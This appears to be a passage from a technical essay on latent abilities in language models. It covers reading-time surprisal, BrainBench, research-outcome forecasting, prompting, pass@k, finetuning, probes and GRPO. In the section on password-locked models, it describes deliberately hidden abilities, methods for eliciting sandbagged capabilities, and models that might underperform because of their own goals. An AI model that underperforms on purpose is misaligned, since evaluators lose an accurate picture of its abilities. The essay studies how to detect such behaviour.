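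In *Eye movements reveal a dissociation between prediction and structural processing difficulty*, Timkey, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this on garden-path sentences, which lead readers towards one interpretation and then rule it out. In "The hiker found the dog was a delightful companion", most people first think the hiker came across a dog, and have to reinterpret the sentence when they reach "was". Inserting "that" after "found" removes the ambiguity.

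The researchers tracked the eyes of 368 native English speakers and obtained 409 sets of surprisal estimates from models trained to predict words, including GPT-2 and different sizes and training stages of Pythia. They used 40 ordinary sentences to estimate how much reading slowed per bit of surprisal, allowing for the length, frequency and position of each word. They then used this estimate to predict how people would read the garden-path sentences. The table shows how much difficulty the ambiguity added, averaged over three types of garden path.

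| Added difficulty | Where | People | Closest model prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time on the word before reading on | Word that ends the ambiguity | 17 ms | 12 ms |
| | Next word | 16 ms | 12 ms |
| Looking back to earlier words | Word that ends the ambiguity | 92% more often | 8% more often |
| | Next word | 102% more often | 21% more often |
| Time until moving past the word, after looking back | Word that ends the ambiguity | 313 ms | 29 ms |
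| | Next word | 584 ms | 29 ms |

The models predicted the delay fairly well when readers carried on, but underpredicted the time by a factor of 11 or more when readers went back. No simple rescaling of surprisal would fix this, because words with similar surprisal had very different times. When readers went back, the average was about 800 ms for words with 12 to 15 bits of surprisal in ordinary sentences, but about 1,840 ms for garden-path words in the same range. Timkey and colleagues suggest that going back reflects a separate process of detecting and repairing a wrong interpretation.

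Models with more parameters and more training data predicted smaller garden-path effects and so matched people less well. *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* (Michaelov and Levy, 2026) proposes an explanation for a similar pattern in ordinary reading. Reading time seems to depend on simple statistics about short runs of words, and modern models have learned more complex ones. Past some point, getting better at predicting the next word can therefore make a model worse at predicting how long a person will look at it.

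The US National Science Foundation (NSF), which supported the research, publicised it in August 2026. Its *What human reading reveals about AI prediction capabilities* treats the results as evidence that models and people process language differently. This is reasonable, but the study compared human behaviour with the models' output probabilities and did not look inside the models. A transformer does a fixed amount of computation per token and has no equivalent of going back. Finetuning can also make a model's probabilities fit people better, and *An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects* (2026) describes finetuned models whose surprisal can account for garden-path effects. A model can predict text better than people do without being a faster or more careful version of a human reader, so what people find difficult is a poor guide to what will be hard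 for a model.

### Results of neuroscience experiments

Better token prediction would matter more if it carried over to predictions people care about. Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, built a test called BrainBench from 2023 *Journal of Neuroscience* abstracts. For each of 200 abstracts, neuroscientists wrote a second version that kept the background and methods but changed the result, for example from a rise in a brain region's activity to a fall. The task was to choose the real abstract.

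The researchers computed each model's perplexity on both versions and counted the version with the lower perplexity as its choice. This used the model's predictions as pretraining had shaped them, without asking it a question. The 15 models averaged 81.4% correct, where guessing would score 50%. The 171 human experts, mostly doctoral students, postdoctoral researchers and academic staff, averaged 63.4%. Keeping only the answers to each question from people in the top fifth for self-rated expertise raised the human average to just 66.2%.

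No finetuning was necessary, and base models did better than versions of the same models finetuned for conversation. When Luo and colleagues trained the base model Mistral-7B on another 1.3 billion tokens of neuroscience papers, its score rose by 3%.

Three results count against the possibility that the models did well because they had already read the papers. A standard check for memorised text, which compares a model's perplexity on a passage with how well an ordinary compression program shrinks it, found no sign of memorisation. The models also did no better on papers from early 2023, which were more likely to have appeared online beforehand. Finally, a small model trained from scratch on published neuroscience that excluded the test papers and preprints still outperformed the experts.

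An edited abstract may also read slightly oddly for reasons unrelated to science, and this worry is harder to dismiss. The models did much worse when they were given only the sentences containing the changed result, so they must use the rest of the abstract, including the methods. But this doesn't fully rule out the worry, because an edit could also clash with the wording of earlier sentences. *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) reports that models trained on scientific text in reverse order also do very well on BrainBench, so models don't need to process a method before its result to find the patterns they rely on. This is another reason not to assume that they reason like neuroscientists.

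The questions that were hard for the models also tended to differ from those that were hard for experts, with a correlation in difficulty of only 0.15, compared with 0.75 between one model and another. The study compared the models with individual experts, so it doesn't show how well a group of experts would do by discussing each abstract or by combining a model's answers with their own.

### Results of AI experiments

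Predicting which AI research ideas will work took more training than BrainBench did. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) took pairs of methods from conference papers, removed the results from the descriptions, and asked which method would do better on most of the paper's benchmarks. They finetuned GPT-4.1, already a finetuned commercial model, on 6,000 earlier pairs and gave it a tool that searched for related papers. The test had 1,585 later pairs, each with at least one method published after the model's training data ended. The search tool could retrieve only older papers.

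GPT-4.1 scored about 52% before finetuning and 77% afterwards. A pair counted as correct only if the model gave the right answer with the two ideas in either order. Random guessing would achieve this on only 25% of pairs, so the 52% may understate GPT-4.1's knowledge because its answers were inconsistent. If so, finetuning could have helped partly by making the answers consistent. The same training raised GPT-3.5, an older model, only from 45% to 54%.

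Twenty-five researchers in natural language processing each judged pairs from a topic they knew, with five people per pair. The majority vote was right on 48.9% of 45 pairs, no better than chance, while the finetuned system scored 64.4%. Counting only the best person on each topic, chosen by their score on these same questions, raised human accuracy to 60.0%.

The test was small, and the system beat the best researchers by only two pairs, 29 to 27. The researchers' majority vote was right on 22. The evidence that the model learned something real comes mainly from the larger test set, which has no human score. A majority vote is usually hard to beat, but voting helps only if the voters are right more often than not, and these researchers apparently had little idea which methods would win.

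Since papers usually report that a new method beats an old one, a model could score well just by favouring the newer idea. Wen and colleagues split the test by whether the newer idea had won and found little difference in accuracy. Attaching the names of famous laboratories to losing ideas also had little effect on the system's predictions. The researchers then had a language model propose hundreds of other shortcuts, such as preferring more specialised ideas. Across the 289 they kept, accuracy averaged 81.3% where the shortcut pointed to the winner and 68.5% where it didn't. The system therefore seems to use some surface features but doesn't depend on them alone.

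They also tested 33 pairs that included an unpublished idea, which makes a leak very unlikely. The system got 21 of them right (63.6%). Someone guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time, so this supports the main result only weakly.

Later work suggests that training on real outcomes matters more than model size. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports that finetuned smaller models match or beat frontier models at a similar task. In both studies, the training labels record which idea won rather than which one researchers preferred. Human judgment therefore doesn't limit the models' accuracy, just as it didn't limit the network that learned to tell a patient's sex from retinal images. But the skill needed to outperform the researchers came at least partly from those labels, and pretraining alone had not made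 it usable.

### Traits of unknown authors

Inferring facts about the writer helps to predict almost any page, so pretraining should favour this skill. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) tested whether nine language models could infer eight traits, including age, sex, income and location, from the comments of 520 Reddit users. In one illustration, a user complains about waiting for a "hook turn" on the way to work, and GPT-4 infers that the user lives in Melbourne, where drivers use that manoeuvre.

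GPT-4's first guess was right 85.5% of the time, and one of its first three was right 95.2% of the time. It was most accurate at guessing sex (97.8%) and least accurate at guessing income (62.5%). OpenAI had finetuned it to be a chat model, but it had no finetuning for this task. The researchers checked whether it had memorised the comments and found only a few common links and quotations.

These numbers measure agreement with human judgements, so they don't show superhuman skill. The researchers spent about 112 hours labelling the profiles by hand and kept only labels they felt quite certain about. They could see which forums the comments came from and could search the web for the hardest cases, while GPT-4 saw only the comments. Matching 85.5% of their labels is impressive under those conditions, but if a label was wrong, a model that gave the right answer would be marked wrong, as in the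 ImageNet tests. A fair test of superhuman skill needs facts about the writers that don't depend on anyone's guess. That is partly why the author-gender experiment, described in the section on abilities that people cannot judge, is interesting.

GPT-4 was clearly faster than the labellers. Staab and colleagues estimate that it took 1/240 of the time and cost 1/100 as much. It also inferred many of the 51 traits that the labellers had needed the forums' names to work out. When the researchers ran the comments through a commercial tool that removes place names and other identifying details, GPT-4 still got 55% of locations right, down from 86%. The remaining clues were things like regional slang, which people could learn, though hardly anyone knows the slang of every region.

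### Wide knowledge and weak cues

In the tasks where models do well here, many facts each bear slightly on the answer. A neuroscientist judging an abstract may know a few dozen relevant papers well, while a model has trained on far more. Having more facts helps even when each is weak evidence. If each fact points the right way 55% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority of 25 facts is right about 69% of the time, and the majority of 101 is right about 84%. In practice the facts overlap, so the gain will be smaller, but someone who can use only a few is still at a disadvantage.

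Longer reasoning seems to contribute less. Luo and colleagues suspect that predicting neuroscience depends on many noisy signals, in which case working step by step would not help much. Wen and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 scored 48% when finetuned to write out reasoning before its prediction, compared with 77% when finetuned on the outcomes alone. This is weak evidence against reasoning, because the reasoning came from a model that was close to chance and may have been bad. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) used more than 2,600 records of AI experiments to test predictions about possible changes to a system. Giving the models knowledge from earlier experiments could improve their ranking of the options more than switching to another model or having them reason for longer.

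Tasks that require a long chain of exact steps are different, because one wrong step makes the answer wrong and many weak hints can't correct it. Luo and colleagues expect fields that rely on deduction, such as mathematics, to benefit less from this kind of prediction. In 2023, GPT-4 could infer where Reddit users lived from their word choice about as well as careful investigators could, but in the cipher tests it could hardly ever undo a shift of two letters, which a patient child can do. Later models overcame that weakness through further training and written reasoning, not just better next-token prediction.

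## What it means for an ability to be latent

Whether a network can have a skill that doesn't show in its output depends on what counts as having it. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) gives informal definitions. A model *exhibits* an ability if it gives good answers across a representative set of inputs. It *possesses* the ability if some reasonable prompt would make it do so. A prompt is reasonable if it doesn't itself supply the ability. For example, it may ask the model to translate French words as a professional translator would, but it may not include a French–English dictionary. The ability is *hidden* from anyone who doesn't know a prompt that works.

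These definitions deliberately exclude abilities that only finetuning would bring out, which are the ones the 2020 answer was about. A wider definition has to specify a method and a limit on the resources it uses. An ability is then latent if the model doesn't show it under ordinary prompting but does when someone applies the method within that limit, provided the method doesn't supply the ability itself. Researchers mostly use prompting, repeated sampling, light finetuning and measurements of a network's internal activity, and these methods can lead to different conclusions about the same model.

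### Better prompts

A prompt for a base model is the start of a text, so it can include the first words of the answer. Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, tested SmolLM3-3B, a small base model, on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. It solved 7.6% of them in one attempt. When the researchers made every answer begin with a full stop, a blank line and the word "The", it solved 68.0%. Without that opening, it got at least one correct answer in 16 attempts on only 54.6% of the problems. Taking 16 ordinary samples can therefore miss, on many problems, a skill that prompting brings out.

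A failed prompt is weak evidence that a model lacks a skill. Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.5% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, with a prompt that most of its responses failed to follow. The grading program could find no answer in 94% of them. With four worked examples in the prompt, the same model scored 18.7%. Four examples can teach very little competition mathematics, so most of the improvement must come from showing the model what kind of text to write.

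Javadov, Aitkazinov and colleagues (2026), in *NeuReasoner*, built a more elaborate prompting scheme in which one model breaks a question into steps and answers them in several assigned roles. They compared it with the "thinking mode" of Qwen3, a family of finetuned models that can either answer directly or reason at length first. On the larger models, prompting alone matched or beat thinking mode at revising probabilities given new evidence and at learning from rewards. The scheme also did so in arithmetic and programming, but only with added tools, so those results don't show what prompting can do by itself. Prompting did worse than thinking mode in two games, one where the player decides how far to inflate a balloon that may burst, and another where the payoffs of several gambling machines drift over time. The same network produces both modes, so it clearly had whatever skill thinking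 mode was using, and the prompting scheme failed to bring it out.

### One correct answer among many

The second method is to draw many answers and look for a correct one. The usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. Drawing exactly $k$ answers per problem gives a noisy result, so researchers draw a larger number $n$, count the $c$ correct ones, and work out how often a random choice of $k$ from those $n$ would include a correct one:

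$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

Mark Chen and colleagues at OpenAI published this estimator in 2021 with their work on Codex. The fraction is the chance that all $k$ chosen answers are wrong. Suppose 2 of 10 answers to a problem are correct and $k$ is 3. Of the 120 ways to choose three answers, 56 include only wrong ones, so the estimate is $1 - 56/120 \approx 0.53$. The reported score is the average of these estimates over all problems.

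The scores can rise steeply with $k$. Olmo-3-7B, an open base model from the Allen Institute for AI, solved 42% of MATH-500 with a single answer, but Wang and colleagues estimate its pass@16 at 94%. It is natural to conclude that the model "could" solve nearly all of the problems. For some tests, though, a high pass@k requires no skill whatever. A program that picks at random among four options will score 25% on a multiple-choice test, and its pass@16 will be

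$$1 - 0.75^{16} \approx 0.99$$

Short numerical answers have the same weakness. Every answer in AIME, an American school competition, is a whole number from 0 to 999. Pass@1024 counts a problem as solved if any of 1,024 tries is correct, so a program that guesses uniformly at random would solve about 64% of the problems.

Guessing is very unlikely to succeed when answers are long. Olmo-3-7B also had a pass@16 of 91% on HumanEval, where each answer is a program that has to pass a set of tests, and luck can't plausibly explain that score. But even for long answers, it means little to say that a model "could" produce the right one, because a language model gives some probability, however small, to every token at every step, and therefore to every string. A network with random parameters that treats all 50,000 tokens as equally likely would write any given proof of 100 tokens about once in $10^{470}$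 attempts, so in the loosest sense it can already prove every theorem with a short proof.

The claim that a model can produce a correct answer is informative only with a limit on the number of samples. If the model produces the answer with probability $p$, it takes about $0.7/p$ samples to have an even chance of seeing it. At $p = 1/1000$ that is roughly 700 samples, which takes little compute. At $p = 10^{-470}$, no computer will ever draw enough samples to find it. The sampling settings also matter, because many programs discard the least likely tokens at each step, which makes some strings impossible.

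Pass@k also leaves out the difficulty of picking the correct answer from the samples. Without a checker, a user might take the most common answer. With that method, Olmo-3-7B needed nine samples per problem, and 6.7 times as many tokens, to match its performance with one sample and a well-chosen opening. Voting also fails when the right answer is rare. If a model finds a proof in one sample out of a hundred and makes the same mistake in the other ninety-nine, the problem counts as solved under pass@100, but only someone who can recognise the proof will benefit.

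### Finetuning on abilities that researchers planted

When a model shows a skill only after finetuning, it is hard to tell whether the finetuning revealed the skill or taught it. Greenblatt and colleagues avoided this problem by hiding abilities they knew the models had. They finetuned capable models with about 7 billion parameters to give strong answers when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model, usually Pythia-1B. The resulting "password-locked" models wrote good programs only when given the password. The researchers then finetuned them further without using the password, to see how much training it took to recover the good programs.

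One good demonstration was usually enough to recover most of the hidden performance on tasks with long answers, such as writing code or solving mathematics problems. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred examples. A letter from A to D conveys at most 2 bits, while a worked solution shows in many places what kind of answer is wanted. Demonstrations from one branch of mathematics also unlocked the others, and in a model with a separate password for each subject, training on one subject still recovered much of the hidden performance on the rest.

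A single program can't teach a network to code, so the demonstration must be drawing out an ability the network already had. How much it draws out depends on the quality of the demonstrations. When the examples came from Llama 7B, an older and weaker model, the locked models outperformed Llama 7B but often did much worse than they could with the password.

The researchers also tried training with rewards and no demonstrations, which worked when the locked model's ordinary answers were sometimes correct. Mathematics was harder because answers in the style of Pythia-1B are almost never right, so the reward had little to reinforce. The locked mathematics models therefore had an ability that one or two demonstrations could recover but that almost never appeared in their ordinary samples. By contrast, random guessing on a multiple-choice test gives a high pass@16 even though there is no ability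 for a demonstration to recover.

It is uncertain how far this applies to abilities that nobody deliberately trained. Greenblatt and colleagues had trained the models to be good at these tasks before locking them, which may have made the good behaviour unusually easy to recover. They partly tested this with tiny networks that learned to apply sequences of simple functions. Networks locked from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as those locked during finetuning, though the total was still small.

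Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025), in *The Elicitation Game*, compared several ways of drawing out password-locked abilities. Finetuning worked best, and adding worked examples to the prompt did moderately well. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) describes a way to alter the network's activations directly, using activations recorded from about 40 pairs of honest and deliberately poor answers. The honest recordings are made with the password, or under an equivalent condition, so the method requires that someone has already seen the ability. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) notes that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that underperform because of goals they have developed or reasoning they do in context.

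### Counting how much finetuning it took

The phrase "a little finetuning" is as vague as "could" unless someone measures how much is needed. In 2023, Chunting Zhou and colleagues proposed the *superficial alignment hypothesis*, that a model gains nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and finetuning mostly teaches it which style of text to use with people. They finetuned a 65-billion-parameter model on 1,000 carefully chosen examples, and people often liked its answers as much as those of far more heavily finetuned models.

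The number of examples is a crude measure of how much finetuning could teach a model. If each answer has 500 tokens and each token carries 2 bits, 1,000 answers contain a million bits, which could teach a model a lot. But most of those bits will come from incidental wording that no model could predict, and the measure should exclude them.

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, define one that does. As finetuning goes through its examples for the first time, they record how many bits each correct answer costs the current model (minus the log of the probability it gave) just before the model trains on that answer. When training is over, they measure the finished model's average cost on new examples and subtract it from each of the recorded costs. The total of the differences is the excess description length:

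$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(\ell_i - L_{\text{test}}\big)$$

where $\ell_i$ is the cost of the $i$-th answer and $L_{\text{test}}$ is the finished model's average cost.

Suppose two models train on 1,000 yes-or-no questions. Both start at 50% accuracy, so each answer takes 1 bit to encode, and both finish at 0.1 bits per answer. The first model had already learned the subject but was not responding in the right form, and it reaches 0.1 bits after four examples. Its EDL is $4 \times (1 - 0.1) = 3.6$ bits. The second has to learn the subject and improves steadily over the whole set, so it averages 0.55 bits per answer and its EDL is $1{,}000 \times (0.55 - 0.1) = 450$ bits. The two models have the same scores before and after training and differ only in how quickly they improve. If the answers were decided by coin flips, each would take 1 bit throughout, and the EDL would be close to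 zero because there would be nothing to learn.

*Bits That Count* applies the measure to real models on tasks including arithmetic, reading comprehension and multi-step reasoning. It reports that drawing out an existing ability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching a new one to a comparable level, and that a few bits from a single example are often enough to draw it out.

Another approach is to limit how many parameters finetuning can change. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters can close up to half of the performance gap between a pretrained model and a fully finetuned one, and that training a few thousand to tens of thousands closes 95% of it. At 16 bits each, 100 parameters hold 1,600 bits, about as much as a short text message.

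These counts put an upper limit on how much the finetuning can have taught, which is the main thing we need to know in a dispute about premise 4, but they don't settle every case. A text message is long enough to state a simple rule that the model didn't know, and a network with good general skills might learn the rules of a new card game from one example without any hidden knowledge of the game. Finetuning GPT-4.1 to predict the results of AI experiments used 6,000 labelled pairs, which is far more data than one demonstration, though still far less than pretraining. Nobody has published a count in bits that would show whether that finetuning taught the ability or drew it out. All these measures also require correct answers, so they can't be used directly on an ability whose results nobody knows how to check.

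### Reading the activations

The remaining method examines a model's activations, the numbers its layers compute on the way to a prediction, instead of its output. Researchers train a small classifier, called a *probe*, on these activations. A linear probe only takes weighted sums of them, so if it can recover an answer, the network must already have done most of the computation needed to find it.

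*Structured but Silent* (2026) used linear probes on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a finetuned chat model, to predict what each of 920 test requests would demand of a system. The probes predicted the source a request draws on, the transformation it needs and its effect on the world. They got all three right for 94.0% of the requests, using activations from before the model began its reply.

A successful probe shows that the information is present in an accessible form, but not that the network uses it. A network might accurately count the characters in a line to predict where the line will break, and still give the wrong number when asked. A probe would find the count even though a prompt didn't elicit it. The reverse can happen when a model tracks a ball under five cups. If the model has to write out the swaps to follow them, it may give the right final position, but no probe would find that position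 in its activations before it writes them out.

A probe can also make a network appear to have an ability it lacks, because the probe itself learns from labelled examples. With enough labels and a flexible enough classifier, it could learn the task from features that the network had never combined. Restricting the probe to weighted sums makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

### Opening words that bring out reasoning

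Experiments by Wang and colleagues, published in October 2026, give the clearest recent case of a skill that a base model has but mostly doesn't show. They searched for short openings that improve a base model's answers, without using information about which answers were correct. For each model, a program listed the 20 openings of at most two tokens that the model was most likely to write. The researchers sampled 16 answers to each of 30 practice problems with each opening, then kept the opening whose answers agreed with one another most.

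The best fixed opening for Olmo-3-7B was a full stop and a blank line followed by "Okay". The table compares the model with this opening, the model with no fixed opening, and a version of the model given reinforcement finetuning on mathematics.

| Test | One answer, no opening | One answer, "Okay" | One answer, reinforced model | 16 answers, no opening | 16 answers, "Okay" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
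| MATH-500 | 42.2% | 77.9% | 75.0% | 94.0% | 95.4% |
| GSM8K | 45.1% | 85.9% | 60.5% | 97.4% | 97.7% |
| HumanEval (programs) | 50.2% | 69.8% | 68.5% | 90.8% | 93.9% |
| AIME 2024 | 12.0% | 23.3% | 35.2% | 51.9% | 56.6% |

Choosing one opening out of 20 takes a little over 4 bits, and specifying any two tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 takes only 33, which is too little information to teach a model mathematics. On MATH-500, the opening also hardly changes how many problems the model solves when given 16 attempts at each, so it mainly makes the model do regularly what it already did occasionally. On the hard AIME problems, the model trained with reinforcement learning still does much better than the model given the opening, although that test has only 30 problems.

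Length alone doesn't explain the effect. Answers that began with "Okay" were longer on average, but some other openings made answers twice as long as those and scored lower than using no opening. Replacing the chosen tokens with random ones gave scores between 27% and 47% on MATH-500. None of the openings tested on Llama-3.1-8B helped appreciably.

"Okay" has no special connection with mathematics, so the researchers looked for its source in the training data, which Olmo's makers have published. Olmo's pretraining ends with a stage called mid-training, which uses a smaller and more selective mixture of text. That mixture includes *reasoning traces*, in which an AI system works through a problem at length, and 83% of them begin with "Okay".

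To test whether this caused the effect, they repeated part of mid-training on edited text. One edit replaced every "okay" with "chicken". Another made the same change and also replaced the label "Question:" with "Okay," at the start of short question-and-answer passages. These runs used 10 billion tokens instead of the usual 100 billion, so all the MATH-500 scores are lower.

| Mid-training text | No opening | "Okay" | "Chicken" |
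|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 13.8% | 31.9% | 2.4% |
| "Okay" becomes "chicken" | 23.3% | 38.3% | 37.2% |
| "Okay" also replaces "Question:" | 26.7% | 0.2% | 40.1% |

An opening word works because of the kind of document it usually begins. With the original text, a model whose answer had to start with "Chicken" tended to write about chickens, and on one factorisation problem it invented a puzzle about nuggets. After the edit, it reasoned about the actual problem. A full run on 100 billion edited tokens gave the same result, with 76.9% for "Chicken". After the second edit, a model that started with "Okay" made up a new question instead of answering the one it had.

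"Okay" had already helped before mid-training, so the model must have learned the association partly from earlier text. This would explain why "Okay" kept its effect after the first edit.

### What pretraining collections now contain

The edits changed which word leads to reasoning but left the reasoning traces in place, so they don't show how much of the skill came from those traces. Other comparisons in the same work provide less clean evidence on this. With the unedited text, Olmo-3-7B scored 31.9% with the "Okay" opening after 10 billion tokens of mid-training and 75.4% after the full 100 billion. Some of this gap may arise because the short runs stopped a tenth of the way through a schedule that gradually makes training steps smaller, which usually improves a model towards the end. Even so, the model seems to have gained a large share of its "latent" mathematical skill from the selected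 mixture it was trained on after the main part of pretraining.

For SmolLM3-3B, the researchers varied the amount of AI-written reasoning in the text used for the final stage of pretraining. It normally makes up 0.55% of that text, or about 11 million of the 2 billion tokens in each of their runs. Raising the share to 10% increased the score with "Okay" from 19.3% to 25.1%, and the score with no opening from 5.4% to 9.5%. Since an eighteenfold increase added only about 4 to 6 points, the other text must have contributed much of what the model could do.

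Much of the argument about latent ability began when pretraining meant predicting text that people had put on the web for their own purposes. Developers now add material chosen or generated to teach problem-solving, such as worked solutions, practice questions with answers and long reasoning traces, and they train the base model on it with the same loss as the rest of the text. Finding a skill in such a model therefore doesn't show that ordinary web text produced it. An older model, or one whose published training data lacks this material, would be a better test of the original claim. If the reasoning traces came from models that had gone through reinforcement finetuning, part of what a clever prompt brings out of the new base model is skill that an earlier model learned from rewards.

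## How reinforcement finetuning changes a pretrained model

Reinforcement finetuning samples answers from a model and makes the better ones more likely. Whether this can draw out a latent ability, as premise 4 requires, depends on how often the model's samples show that ability and how well each update generalizes to other answers.

### Scoring answers against their group

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a widely used version of the procedure, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, later used it to train its reasoning model R1. For a prompt $x$, the model writes a group of $G$ answers $y_1,\ldots,y_G$, and a checker gives each one a reward $r_i$. The program then computes each answer's *advantage*, which is the distance of its reward from the group's average, measured in standard deviations:

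$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\ldots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\ldots,r_G)}$$

Suppose the model writes four answers to a mathematics problem and only one is correct. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with an average of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.43. The correct answer has an advantage of $0.75/0.43 \approx 1.73$, and each wrong answer has $-0.25/0.43 \approx -0.58$. The table gives the advantages for every possible result in a group of four.

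| Correct answers | Advantage of each correct answer | Advantage of each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none to score | 0 |
| 1 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 2 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 3 | 0.58 | −1.73 |
| 4 | 0 | none to score |

Write $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ for the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ writes answer $y$. In its simplest form, the update is

$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; \sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$$

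The gradient $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$ points in the direction in parameter space that raises the probability of $y_i$ fastest. The update moves the parameters in that direction if the advantage is positive and in the opposite direction if it is negative.

A program may make several updates from one set of samples, which could push the model too far. GRPO therefore maximises a more cautious quantity:

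$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\min\Big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\;\text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\Big)\;-\;\beta\,\text{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

Here $|y_i|$ is the number of tokens in the answer, and $\rho_{i,t}$ is a token's current probability divided by its probability when the model generated it. The clip function keeps this ratio between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.2 and a token in a good answer starts with a probability of 10%, raising that probability above 12% brings no further gain until the program draws new samples. The last term penalises drift from the starting model, $\pi_0$.

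An older method, PPO, trains a second network, usually about as large as the model itself, to estimate the expected score. GRPO uses the group's average score instead, which saves a lot of memory and computation. GRPO also gives rare successes a large weight. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$, the advantage of a correct answer in a large group is about $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ (Mroueh, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*). At a success rate of 1%, the advantage is about 10 for each correct answer and −0.1 for each failure.

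Every token in an answer gets the same advantage. If the correct answer in the group of four includes an irrelevant remark about the weather, the update makes that remark more likely too. Only comparisons over many groups can separate the remark from the steps that mattered.

### The ideal solution with a penalty for drift

Without the penalty, the ideal solution is to put all the probability on the answers with the highest reward. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse, and note that it makes a model's text less fluent and less varied. The penalty uses the KL divergence, which measures how far one distribution has moved from another:

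$$\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

If training maximises the average reward minus $\beta$ times this divergence, the ideal solution for each prompt has a simple form:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_0(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(y)/\beta\big)$$

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) proves this in a few lines by setting the derivative with respect to each answer's probability to zero. Then $\log \pi^*(y)$ equals $\log \pi_0(y) + r(y)/\beta$ plus a constant that is the same for every answer. Korbak and colleagues interpret this as Bayes' rule, with the old probability as the prior and the exponential of the reward as the evidence. The formula is much older in physics, where it is called the Boltzmann distribution, and *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) notes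 that language model researchers largely rediscovered it.

Now let the reward be 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. If the starting model is right with probability $p$, the ideal model is right with probability

$$p^* = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + (1-p)}$$

With $\beta = 0.2$, the factor $e^{1/\beta}$ is $e^5 \approx 148$, so training multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 148. If the correct answer starts with a probability of 1%, its probability rises to $1.48/(1.48+0.99)$, or about 60%. A starting probability of one in a million rises to about 0.015%, and a probability of zero does not change.

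Low-temperature sampling, by contrast, favours whatever was already likely. On the misleading husky photographs, where only 20% of labellers were right, rewarding the true answer with the same $\beta$ would raise that 20% to about 97%. A correct minority answer can therefore become the most likely one, provided its initial share isn't too small.

### The exploration limit

The formula assumes that training can weigh every possible answer, but a real program sees only the ones it samples. A group gives no signal if all its answers are right or all are wrong, because every advantage is then zero. The chance that a group of $G$ contains at least one of each is

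$$1 - (1-p)^G - p^G$$

With 16 samples per group and a success rate of 1%, about 15% of groups give a usable signal, which is slow but workable. At a success rate of one in 100,000, only about one group in 6,250 does, so the model writes around 100,000 answers for each success it can learn from. Larger groups increase the share of usable groups only in proportion to their size, so with 64 samples, as in *DeepSeekMath*, it would be about one in 1,560.

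Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, gave a small finetuned model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a list of the connections in a graph with ten branches of ten points each, all leading from one centre. The model had to find the route from the centre to a named end point. During training with a close variant of GRPO, it never produced a correct route, so it learned nothing.

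Three methods meant to help with rare rewards failed too. One gives credit to individual steps by completing the answer several times from each point and checking whether the success rate changes. When every completion fails, all the steps get the same score. Another uses a different, stronger model to write the completions. This produced different scores for many steps, but the answers of the model being trained degenerated into repeated characters or words. The third rewards at least one success among several attempts, and it also needs a success before the model can start learning.

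### Weaker penalties and moving starting points

The formula also allows reinforcement to promote answers the starting model rarely gives, if $\beta$ is small enough. Developers often use a much smaller value than 0.2 or no penalty at all. *DeepSeekMath* used 0.04, and Prakash and Buvanesh give 0.001 as the current standard. With rewards of 0 and 1, a $\beta$ of 0.04 would multiply the odds of success by $e^{25}$, or about 72 billion, which is enough to make a one-in-a-million answer almost certain. *AgentMath* (2025) leaves the penalty out "to facilitate exploration", and *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) also omits it.

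GRPO's own scaling of the rewards matters too. Mroueh derives the ideal solution for rewards divided by their standard deviation and finds that, apart from a small stabilising constant, one round multiplies the odds by

$$\exp\!\left(\frac{1}{\beta\sqrt{p(1-p)}}\right)$$

At a success rate of 1% and $\beta = 0.2$, this is more than $10^{21}$ instead of 148. The figure assumes that the program knows the success rate exactly and optimises perfectly, so no real run will match it. But it shows that a penalty of this size need not stop a rare answer from becoming common, although finding that answer in the first place is harder.

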